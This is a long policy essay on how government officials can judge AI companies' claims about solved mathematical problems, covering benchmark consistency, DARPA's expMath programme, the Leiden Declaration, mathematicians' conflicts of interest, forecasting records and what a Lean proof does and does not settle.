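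Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, makes the case for general ability. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and Mollick thinks the model is "almost" there. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, which combine computer tasks with other things. Brockman's announcement that AGI had arrived could be nearly true by this definition and still be a poor guide for a ministry hoping to replace a department. Mollick also thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, but tests published two weeks later found that simple errors persist.

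### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could see whether a model that solved one version also solved the others.

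The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five could still solve every family of questions when one success in several tries was enough, so the lower scores reflected inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

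Much of this fall follows from simple arithmetic. A system that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. An agency that used a system with the same accuracy to process 10,000 forms would get about 300 wrong. To tell whether that is worse than its present staff, the agency would also need to know their error rate.

Kelly and colleagues designed the exam to make models fail, so its scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted each failure to seem absurd to an ordinary reader. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, which makes some of the models in the comparison.

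Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models had all failed the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions in all three runs. Astra ranked first alone in 11 of the 21 visual abilities but scored below a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving colours.

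Some of the results for vision are good. In *FlowBench* (2026), Astra judged distances and positions in pictures of real scenes more accurately than people did. It scored 85.6% on questions about which objects lay within a given distance, against 71.3% for people, although the two groups answered different subsets of the questions. In simulated scenes, people did better than every model that had no special training for the task. Even a claim that a model is "good at vision" is therefore too broad to be much use to a buyer.

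### What an official can infer from a solved problem

A solved open problem is strong evidence that a company's system can find a long and exact argument, given enough computing and whatever human help it had. It is also decent evidence about other work that a computer can check, including software and computer security, where an attempted break-in either works or fails. OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, in the same paragraph as its FrontierMath result. An official who dismisses a theorem as a publicity stunt could therefore underestimate a real danger.

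Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of ability at work that nobody can check automatically. A tax office, for example, might want to use AI to find errors in the software that calculates what people owe, and to decide whether someone had a reasonable excuse for paying late. If an AI system proves a theorem, the office should be more optimistic about using it for the first job, but the proof is little evidence that it can do the second, where two experienced officials might disagree and no program can determine who is right.

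Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of reliability, because a company with a checker can discard any number of failed attempts. Suppose a system finds the right argument once in every thousand attempts. With a checker and 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving the problem, but a customer who asks once and has no checker has a 99.9% chance of getting a wrong answer. Nearly all the attempts by OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem could fail without doing harm, but a tax office has to send each taxpayer a single decision.

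The office could get much better evidence from its own files. It could test the product it intends to buy, rather than an unreleased model, on several hundred old cases that experienced staff have already reviewed. Running each case several times would show how consistent the decisions are. The office should also record how long its staff take to find the mistakes, because a system that is usually right can still cost more than it saves if somebody has to check everything it writes.

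## How governments have used claims about AI and mathematics

The Leiden Declaration's advice assumes that policymakers get their idea of AI from press releases and newspapers. Government documents from 2025 and 2026 give little support to this assumption. They rarely mention mathematical results, and there is no known case of officials basing a decision on a false one. But ministers also form opinions by reading the news and talking to companies in private, and the documents don't cite these influences.

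### Mathematics in national plans

On 23 July 2025, four days after OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, the Trump administration published its national strategy for AI, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). Its introduction predicts, without citing a source, that AI will lead to "breakthroughs in scientific and mathematical theory", along with new drugs and materials. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, so the prediction has proved right.

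No decision in the plan seems to depend on that sentence. The science section gives protein structures and new materials as examples of what AI can already produce, and proposes automated laboratories for subjects such as chemistry and biology. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) describes the main aims for research as better datasets and more access to computing. Both would be useful even if no AI system had ever proved a theorem.

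The declaration's advice on hype conflicts more directly with the White House's position on AI adoption. The White House argues that the main obstacle is now slow uptake rather than a shortage of good models, and it blames this partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology." It wants a "try-first" culture and access to the most advanced language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. It cites no evidence that the distrust is misplaced. An official who doubts a company's claim could easily be seen as an obstacle to adoption.

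However, the White House also tells agencies to evaluate AI systems for their own work, and wants standards bodies to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and energy. It admits that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. An agency that did all of this would learn more about a product than any mathematician could tell it, while one that followed only the instruction to adopt AI would depend heavily on the seller.

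The other large American initiative is the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research with AI. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and it involves all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories (U.S. Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, 2026). The department has set 26 challenges, and its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists manufacturing, buildings, biotechnology and minerals first. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, emphasised data and computing power when he described the plans in February (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

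Britain's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025, has five priority fields, including medical research and fusion energy but not mathematics. The European Commission's October 2025 strategy centres on RAISE, a virtual institute meant to give scientists shared computing and data.

Legislators hear from companies more directly. Sam Altman testified to the American Senate in May 2025, and other executives have appeared before committees since. There is no known case of a mathematical result presented at a hearing changing a vote or a bill. The House Science Committee (2026) briefed its members before a January hearing on the Action Plan, citing statutes, White House pages and an earlier report by the House's own task force. Citing official sources protects legislators from the claims in press releases only if somebody checked those claims before they first appeared in an official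 document.

### A report written for governments

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI, is the closest case to officials receiving a company's unverified scores. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to its advisory panel.

Writing on the first edition ended in early December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 two weeks later, so Bengio added a note about the model's scores on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. He made clear that the results came from OpenAI, which had not released the model. Outsiders had confirmed only some of them, including the abstract reasoning score, which that test's organisers had measured themselves. Governments received the report in late January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris and well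 before OpenAI released the model.

Bengio's note was mainly about subjects other than mathematics, and nobody has shown that the scores he reported were wrong. Even careful experts sometimes rely on announcements because waiting for a proper check would mean leaving out important news. Bengio reported the most important news of the month before anyone could check it properly and named the source, which seems better than leaving it out.

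The second edition, published in February 2026, told governments that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad questions. This was accurate, since the Olympiad's graders had certified Google's score. The report also warned that performance was uneven and that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, so the full passage did not imply that a model good at mathematics is good at everything. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, it is hard to connect the passage with any decision.

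### DARPA pays for its own tests

The American government has also commissioned research on AI and mathematics. In March 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the military, invited proposals for a three-year programme called expMath. According to DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), the programme aims to create an AI collaborator that will speed up mathematics "by orders of magnitude".

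DARPA thinks mathematics is slow mainly because people have to break hard problems into lemmas, smaller results that together prove a theorem. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If somebody claims to have a complete list of the primes, we can multiply them all together and add 1. By the lemma, the result has a prime factor, but dividing it by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the list must have missed one. Once somebody has thought of the lemma, the rest of the proof is fairly easy.

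The programme tests this skill by removing a lemma from a paper or textbook. The AI system must propose the missing lemma or an equivalent one, translate it into a language such as Lean, prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language. DARPA wants systems to succeed on 90% of the test problems and to work 100 times as fast as a graduate student. DARPA (2025) told bidders that measuring the speed-up would require research with human subjects, ideally within the first year.

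Under the rules, some teams develop the software and others evaluate it every six months, and no organisation may do both. Developers hand over the complete software about a month before each evaluation. Evaluators also need a plan to ensure that the hidden lemmas weren't in the system's training data. These rules avoid the main weaknesses of OpenAI's 2024 FrontierMath score.

A target based on speed may still leave out much of what matters. In *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval*, De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues (2026) describe using language models and Lean to extend one of their theorems. The work took about six weeks, roughly as long as they thought writing the proof carefully by hand would have taken, so their speed-up by DARPA's measure was about 1. They still preferred working this way because they found it more instructive and enjoyable. Models have improved a lot since then,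 so the same job might be much faster now.

DARPA consulted mathematicians, and its notes record conversations with Terence Tao, Akshay Venkatesh and Helmut Hofer. It writes that three Fields medallists advocate AI and formal methods. Hofer has never won the medal, so the third may be Peter Scholze, whose use of Lean is the subject of the next note. Most of the 28 notes cite research papers, several of them by Google DeepMind staff, but the note on Scholze cites a magazine article and another cites OpenAI's announcement of an early coding tool. DARPA's approach is roughly what the Declaration recommended a year later.

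The agency also exaggerates. In its call for proposals, it claims that mathematics "arguably won World War II", partly through jet propulsion, which came too late to have much effect on the war. Government agencies compete for budgets as companies compete for investors, so they too have reasons to promise a great deal. Policymakers should keep this in mind when they learn about AI from another department.

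Companies also had plenty of opportunity to present themselves. According to DARPA's *expMath* page, more than 130 people attended the kickoff event. The page includes recordings of talks by five companies, among them Harmonic and Axiom Math, with a notice that posting the material doesn't imply endorsement. The five recordings last 82 minutes, compared with 11 for the official programme overview. These talks may be a more realistic example of how officials hear companies' claims than a minister reading a press release, and many people in the audience were able to ask difficult questions.

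DARPA asked the examiners to cover three areas in particular, each with an example: fluid equations (the Navier–Stokes problem), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and the theory of computation (P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve). HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* records that in March 2026 DARPA awarded the University of California, Los Angeles, a three-year contract worth up to $5,046,736. Before the end of November, AI systems had settled the first two problems in work outside the programme, but P versus NP is still open.

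expMath still has a purpose, because the problems were only meant to indicate areas for tests, and DARPA wants tools that mathematicians can use and inspect. The agency strongly encourages open-source software and doesn't expect to restrict publication. But its page describes "a wide gap" between the best AI and research in pure mathematics. That description was fair in March 2025 but is now badly out of date.

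Governments also can't learn much from the programme about other uses of AI. When a bidder asked whether DARPA was interested in applications to science, business or software, the agency answered that the programme "focuses on pure math."

Some signatories of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* might refuse to take part in DARPA's expMath program. The Declaration calls for laboratories independent of industry, and public money for independent evaluation serves a similar purpose. But the Declaration also asks mathematicians to consider whether their research could be used in warfare and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. DARPA justifies expMath by its benefits to national security, including faster ways to factor large numbers, which could break some widely used encryption.

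### Official responses to the Declaration

No government, ministry or parliament appears to have responded publicly to the Leiden Declaration in its first six months. The organisers list reactions from journals, universities, mathematical societies and OpenAI on the Declaration's news page, but none from a government. The list is a selection, though they would presumably have included a ministry's reply.

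The closest thing to an official response came from the Rathenau Instituut, a publicly funded body that advises the Dutch parliament on science and technology, which discussed the Declaration on 8 October 2026. Its *AI in de wetenschap 5* contrasts the mathematicians' warning with OpenAI's claim to be making major academic contributions. The institute's researchers interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities, who mostly used commercial models, often at their own expense. In a few cases they relied on a model to find errors in a paper. The institute calls on policymakers and science organisations for a clear vision of how AI affects scientific values, which is a broader matter than how to treat a company's announcement.

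The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University endorsed the Declaration on 24 July. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency, funds the institute, but this funding doesn't make the endorsement a government position.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) had a chance to take the matter further that month at its General Assembly in New York, which 157 delegates from 66 countries attended on 20 and 21 July (IMU, 2026). None of the fifteen resolutions was about AI, but the delegates also discussed many other issues and may still have raised it. In the only listed resolution with a clear political subject, the Assembly asked members to help maintain contact between mathematicians in different countries. At the congress that followed in Philadelphia, a panel on research and publishing included a presentation of the Declaration.

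Some of the union's members advise governments, although the union itself doesn't represent any. One of these members is the US National Academy of Sciences, which should have received the circular in which Sorger announced the endorsement. It is unknown whether anyone there passed it on.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, companies and government met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government agencies, guided by mathematicians, with AI safety among their aims. Officials in these partnerships could learn of doubtful claims from colleagues, but they would also be working with the companies that make the claims.

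### Public bodies that examine AI

The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced AI models. They employ technical staff, and companies have given them access to some models before release, so they can check things that university mathematicians can't. They mainly look for security dangers. Their joint test of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024, covered computer security, biology and software development.

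CAISI sometimes tests AI models on mathematics. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, including problems from mathematics competitions. It ran the models itself instead of relying on DeepSeek's scores. An official could reasonably trust such a test to show which model is better at competition problems, but it wouldn't show whether a company's theorem was new or important, or how much the company's staff had helped.

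The choice of DeepSeek also shows how politics can influence what a public institute examines. The White House asks CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views. An American institute has less political reason to embarrass an American company over an inflated claim about a theorem, especially when the government sees that company as an asset in competing with China.

National academies can assess importance and novelty, but they usually work slowly. In June 2023 the American academies held a workshop on AI for mathematical reasoning, funded by the National Science Foundation, and published the proceedings later that year. Such a document can explain the subject well to officials, but it takes too long to produce to help them assess a new announcement.

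In Britain, the Fellows of the Royal Society who signed the September letter, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), wanted their academy to act much faster. *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reported the letter the next morning. The Fellows used an official route to warn that people were taking AI too lightly, while the Declaration's advice on hype is meant to prevent the opposite error.

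None of these organisations is responsible for routinely checking companies' mathematical announcements. Securities and consumer regulators can punish some false claims, but only after companies have made them and only when they affect investors or customers. A minister who needs to know within a day whether a theorem matters still has to find someone to ask.

### Whether corrections reach officials

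Gowers argues that people quickly expose exaggerated claims. This would be more reassuring if the officials who heard the claims also heard the corrections, but there is no public evidence on whether they do. For example, no official is on record as repeating the false claim about ten Erdős problems, so nobody can check whether officials who heard it later learned that it was false.

This absence of evidence gives Gowers some support, since a false claim that never influences a decision does little harm outside mathematics. But the evidence may just be private. A researcher could look for it by requesting the briefings that science ministries prepared in October 2025, the month of the Erdős claim. If officials passed the claim on, the researcher could check later briefings for a correction. The same method would work for OpenAI's o3 score, which stood uncorrected for much longer.

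Official documents can preserve an error long after specialists have corrected it. A national strategy may stay in force for years, and other officials will cite it, whereas a company can delete a post in seconds. The clearest outdated statement in the documents discussed here is DARPA's claim of a "wide gap", which now makes AI look weaker than it is. Few people will bother to point out an understatement on an agency's page, though critics have good reason to expose a company that exaggerates.

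DARPA can learn of its mistake from its examiners, who report every six months, rather than from arguments on social media. If they find that the systems can already supply nearly every missing lemma, the agency can set harder tests. But the examiners test only the software that DARPA pays for, and the results that overtook the programme in 2026 came from elsewhere, some from unreleased models.

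## Which experts governments could consult, and how reliable they are

Officials who want a mathematician's opinion of an AI company's claim will probably think first of Terence Tao. He won the Fields Medal in 2006, explains mathematics well to outsiders and has followed AI's progress closely for years. He has also advised government. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) includes a biography that lists him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology from 2021. AI companies also like to be seen with him, and OpenAI posted that biography in March 2026 with a recording of Tao and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussing mathematical discovery.

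### Ties to AI companies

Two days after posting the recording, OpenAI published an article reporting that Tao considered AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), he had compared one of its models to a mediocre graduate student in September 2024. In May he appeared in the promotional video that prompted Michael Harris to complain about always turning to the same person, as AFP reported in The Star. Harris called Tao very generous and didn't accuse him of saying anything false. Harris's objection would apply even if Tao had no contact with OpenAI, because one mathematician knows only part of the subject.

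By September Tao had become much more critical. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao thought the situation had become much worse and that companies were racing to build autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society." By signing the medallists' statement that same week, he accepted that models can solve major problems. An official who had seen only the video would have overestimated Tao's trust in the companies, but not how capable he thought their models were.

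The advertisement doesn't seem to have made Tao reluctant to criticise either. In August, Tao (2026) complained in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* of "severe reporting bias" in the public evidence, because people announce successes but not failures. He added that they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the amount of human help. The Declaration's signatories make much the same complaint.

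Timothy Gowers has published the kind of disclosure that officials should ask for. He has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, receives some models a few days before their release, and uses OpenAI's Pro models for free. The company has never paid him. He also leads a Cambridge group that tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. He points out that language models have taken away one of the group's main motives, so leading it may not make him favour AI.

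The free subscription is a small favour, since a graduate student interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* pays $200 a month for his own. Early access is probably worth more to someone who writes about AI, and a company could take it away from a harsh critic.

Some mathematicians have closer ties to AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He took the job because he thinks AI is dangerous. Geordie Williamson has written papers with AI companies, yet he said in Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* that he would push a button to make AI go away. Working with a company is therefore a poor guide to what a mathematician thinks of AI, though it may be a better guide to what they will say about that company in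 public.

Much less is public about paid consulting. First Proof temporarily banned its contributors from such work, which suggests that companies were offering it, but there seems to be no public register. Many FrontierMath contributors had a tie to an AI company without knowing it. Institutions can have ties too, as does the mathematics foundation to which OpenAI pledged money. Meetings are also hard to trace. About 40 leading mathematicians met off the record at OpenAI's offices in August to discuss their profession's future, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*.

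Journalists can also have ties to AI companies. A Washington Post report on an OpenAI summit for mathematicians, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), includes a note that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

A government that refused to consult anyone with such ties would lose some of the people who know the newest models best. Emily Riehl, a mathematician who spoke at the July congress in Philadelphia, observed that access seems to go mainly to well-connected and mostly male colleagues. But plenty of younger mathematicians use commercial models without such ties. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. Of the 181 who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves and 12%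 had free access from an AI laboratory. The survey was shared by email and word of mouth, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, they suggest that an official could find experienced, independent users fairly easily.

### Mathematicians' own interests

Even mathematicians with no ties to AI companies have reasons to hope that AI is less capable than it seems. Fortune (2026) reported in July that federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72% under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation. PhD admissions at leading American research universities were down 15%. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, fears that talk of AI "eating" mathematics will become another excuse for cuts.

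A mathematician who tells a ministry that AI can do most of a researcher's work may be helping it to justify closing a department. This fear has some basis. Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame told Understanding AI about a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. But nobody has shown that the report's argument relied on a false claim.

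Colleagues may also put pressure on those who make alarming forecasts. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that Tsimerman's warnings were irresponsible. Harris complained that such talk from a Fields medallist was guaranteed to discourage people from entering the subject. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether Tsimerman is right. He thinks mathematicians treat "true-but-scary things" as taboo.

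The same interests can also lead people to exaggerate. A profession that wants protection may overstate the threat, and researchers who work on AI can attract grants by emphasising its promise. Students have the most at stake. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. Most of the students whom Scientific American's reporter approached at the congress wouldn't give their names, and some feared professional penalties for expressing an opinion. An official who offers confidentiality may hear franker advice, but nobody outside the ministry can check it.

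Nobody has shown that mathematicians deliberately understate what AI can do. Some of the best-known, the 25 medallists, have publicly accepted that models can solve major problems, although saying so could harm funding for their own subject. Officials therefore have more reason to believe this claim from them than from an AI company's press release.

### What mathematicians predicted

Mathematicians have been much better at judging AI's finished results than at predicting what it would do next. When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, Terence Tao said he thought the problems would resist AI for at least several years. Twenty-two months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier, which Epoch AI had added after Tao made his prediction.

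Daniel Litt of Toronto, one of the most careful commentators on AI and mathematics, made a similar mistake after the Olympiad results of July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answering, "Obviously not." Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 16 months later. Litt had listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but he also warned that some or all of them might soon disappear.

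In March 2025 Litt also bet money with Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best of 2025. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), for Besiroglu to win, a system must be able by March 2030 to produce number theory work good enough for the *Annals*, without detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will judge the outcome.

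Daniel Litt offered odds of three to one, so he would pay three units if he lost and receive one if he won. That makes sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). If a ministry had asked him how likely such papers were by 2030, he would have said 25% or less in March 2025 and more than 50% eleven months later. The bet is still open because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than $100,000 and isn't number theory, and Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis himself.

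Litt's bet is still a good model for expert advice, because he stated what would count as success, by when and at what price. Few mathematicians' forecasts are that clear. At the press conference where Tsimerman announced his move, Yu Deng, another of the new Fields medallists, predicted that people would keep supplying the theories and ideas while AI handled some of the technical details. Tsimerman told Understanding AI the next day that AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at what they do now. An official who consulted only one of these two Fields medallists would therefore get a different forecast depending on which one they chose.

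Greg Burnham of Epoch AI has a plausible explanation for many of the mistakes. He thinks mathematicians, like many other people, tend to comment on what models can do today without considering how fast they are improving. Mathematicians also have no access to most unreleased models, such as those that disproved the unit distance conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Some predictions were accurate. Tao told the Philadelphia congress in July that mathematicians were very close to having a major result, proved and verified, that no human could explain. The Riemann proof fitted this description four months later. People tend to remember a famous mathematician's failed forecasts more than the successful ones, so a handful of quotations isn't enough to judge how often mathematicians are wrong. Nobody seems to have scored a representative sample of their predictions.

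### Who forecast AI progress best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about AI as a whole with what had happened by October. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

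Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium problems. Their median answer was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that, but his complaint in October that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its failure rate was fair.

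Todd made some of the same errors and explains one of them well. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score that has gone from 2% to 4% keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more periods of the same length, but someone who assumes it gains two points each time may expect only 10%.

These results pose a problem for the Leiden Declaration's advice. An official who asked AI experts instead of company leaders how fast the technology would improve would have gotten a less accurate forecast. The leaders had a stronger commercial incentive to exaggerate, but they could also see unreleased models months before anyone else. That early access may have affected the accuracy of their forecasts more than the incentive did.

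The same results also support consulting experts, because experts did better than the public, and an official who asks nobody will probably guess much as the public does. The Declaration's warning concerns claims about existing products, and checking those is a different task from forecasting. For example, Thomas Bloom didn't have to predict what AI would do in 2027 to correct OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems.

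Todd's comparison also covers a short period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid progress looks accurate. Many of the questions depended on the same trend, so a dozen successful forecasts may be little better evidence of skill than one. If progress slows, the company leaders could become the least accurate group.

In other comparisons, forecasts were sometimes accurate or too high. Epoch AI reports a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated progress on a computer security benchmark by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, so developments they had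 expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

Economic forecasts held up better than technical ones. Most forecasters expected no large effects on national output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees there have been none. An official who heard only that everyone had underestimated AI might expect far more disruption than has occurred.

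### Checking the unit distance announcement

Suppose an official at a science ministry has to write the minister a short note by the evening of 20 May on OpenAI's announcement about the unit distance conjecture. A mathematician can help with some questions but not all.

| Question | Whom to ask | What the official could have learned in May |
|---|---|---|
| Is the disproof correct? | A specialist, preferably one OpenAI didn't choose | Yes. Nine mathematicians had already studied it. |
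| Is it new? | A specialist in the methods as well as one in the problem | The answer was new, but the model drew on earlier papers. |
| Is it important? | Mathematicians from more than one field | It settled a famous question in its field and had no obvious practical use. |
| How much did people help? | OpenAI, and then a specialist who can interpret its records | Nobody outside could say exactly, because the prompts were missing. |
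| Will it affect jobs or growth? | Economists | The disproof is very little evidence either way. |
| Does it create a security risk? | Government testers and security specialists | The theorem creates none, but the model might need testing. |
| How fast is AI improving? | Forecasters, independent testers and company researchers | Faster than most people had expected. |

The official should choose the specialists by the proof's methods as well as its subject. The conjecture belongs to discrete geometry, but in remarks quoted in Silicon Reckoner, Victor Wang, one of the nine commentators, traced some of the model's ideas to papers by the number theorists Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A geometer who had never read those papers might think the model had invented more than it did.

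The importance of a mathematical result is easy to misreport. Noga Alon of Princeton called the problem arguably the best known in discrete geometry. He was describing how well specialists in that branch knew the problem, but a minister might think he was calling its solution one of the greatest achievements in mathematics.

In his comments for the announcement, Gowers assumed that a much smaller model would soon be able to do what a large one can do now, and noted that solving lots of problems might otherwise be too expensive. A mathematician can see that cost matters, but the official would have to ask OpenAI or a computing expert what the run cost. The ministry has an advantage over a university department because it can make such information a condition of any contract.

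The official's note might read roughly as follows. OpenAI's model has correctly answered a well-known question in geometry, using some existing ideas. The result has no immediate practical use. The company hasn't disclosed exactly how much its staff helped or how often the model fails. The result doesn't show that the products on sale can do the ministry's work, but it is a good reason to test them again.

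Such a note should carry a date by which somebody will revise it. OpenAI announced its ten further results less than eleven weeks later.

### What a Lean check settles

When a company publishes a Lean proof, an official can often settle whether it is correct without finding a trustworthy specialist. Tao points out that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. It doesn't depend on the reviewer's ties either, because the program that checks the proof gives the same result whoever funds the check, but someone independent still has to read the definitions.

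Tao divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing and accepting it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. Lean deals with verification. A Lean proof is of little help with the other questions on the official's list.

Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing theory, read one of OpenAI's proofs in his field. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complains that the model explained routine preparations at length and introduced the decisive step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. The proof had a Lean version, but he writes that this gave him no understanding. Most officials would be even less likely to find the new idea.

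After OpenAI's October release, Sophie Huiberts made the same complaint on Tao's blog about a much larger collection. In *This is normal bad work* (2026), she counted 372 results in 719 files and found errors serious enough to justify retraction, as well as missing credit for other people's ideas. She thinks anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. An official could ask a company for that explanation, then ask a specialist whether it is right.

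Three results released on 20 November show that a proof can be verified before mathematicians understand it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them by how well mathematicians had digested them. The first, about the Euler equations, had a proof that people could read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, had a clear general strategy but needed a properly written paper. The third, Alpöge's proof of a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, existed only in Lean. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of several modern theories, and he expected digesting it to take some time.
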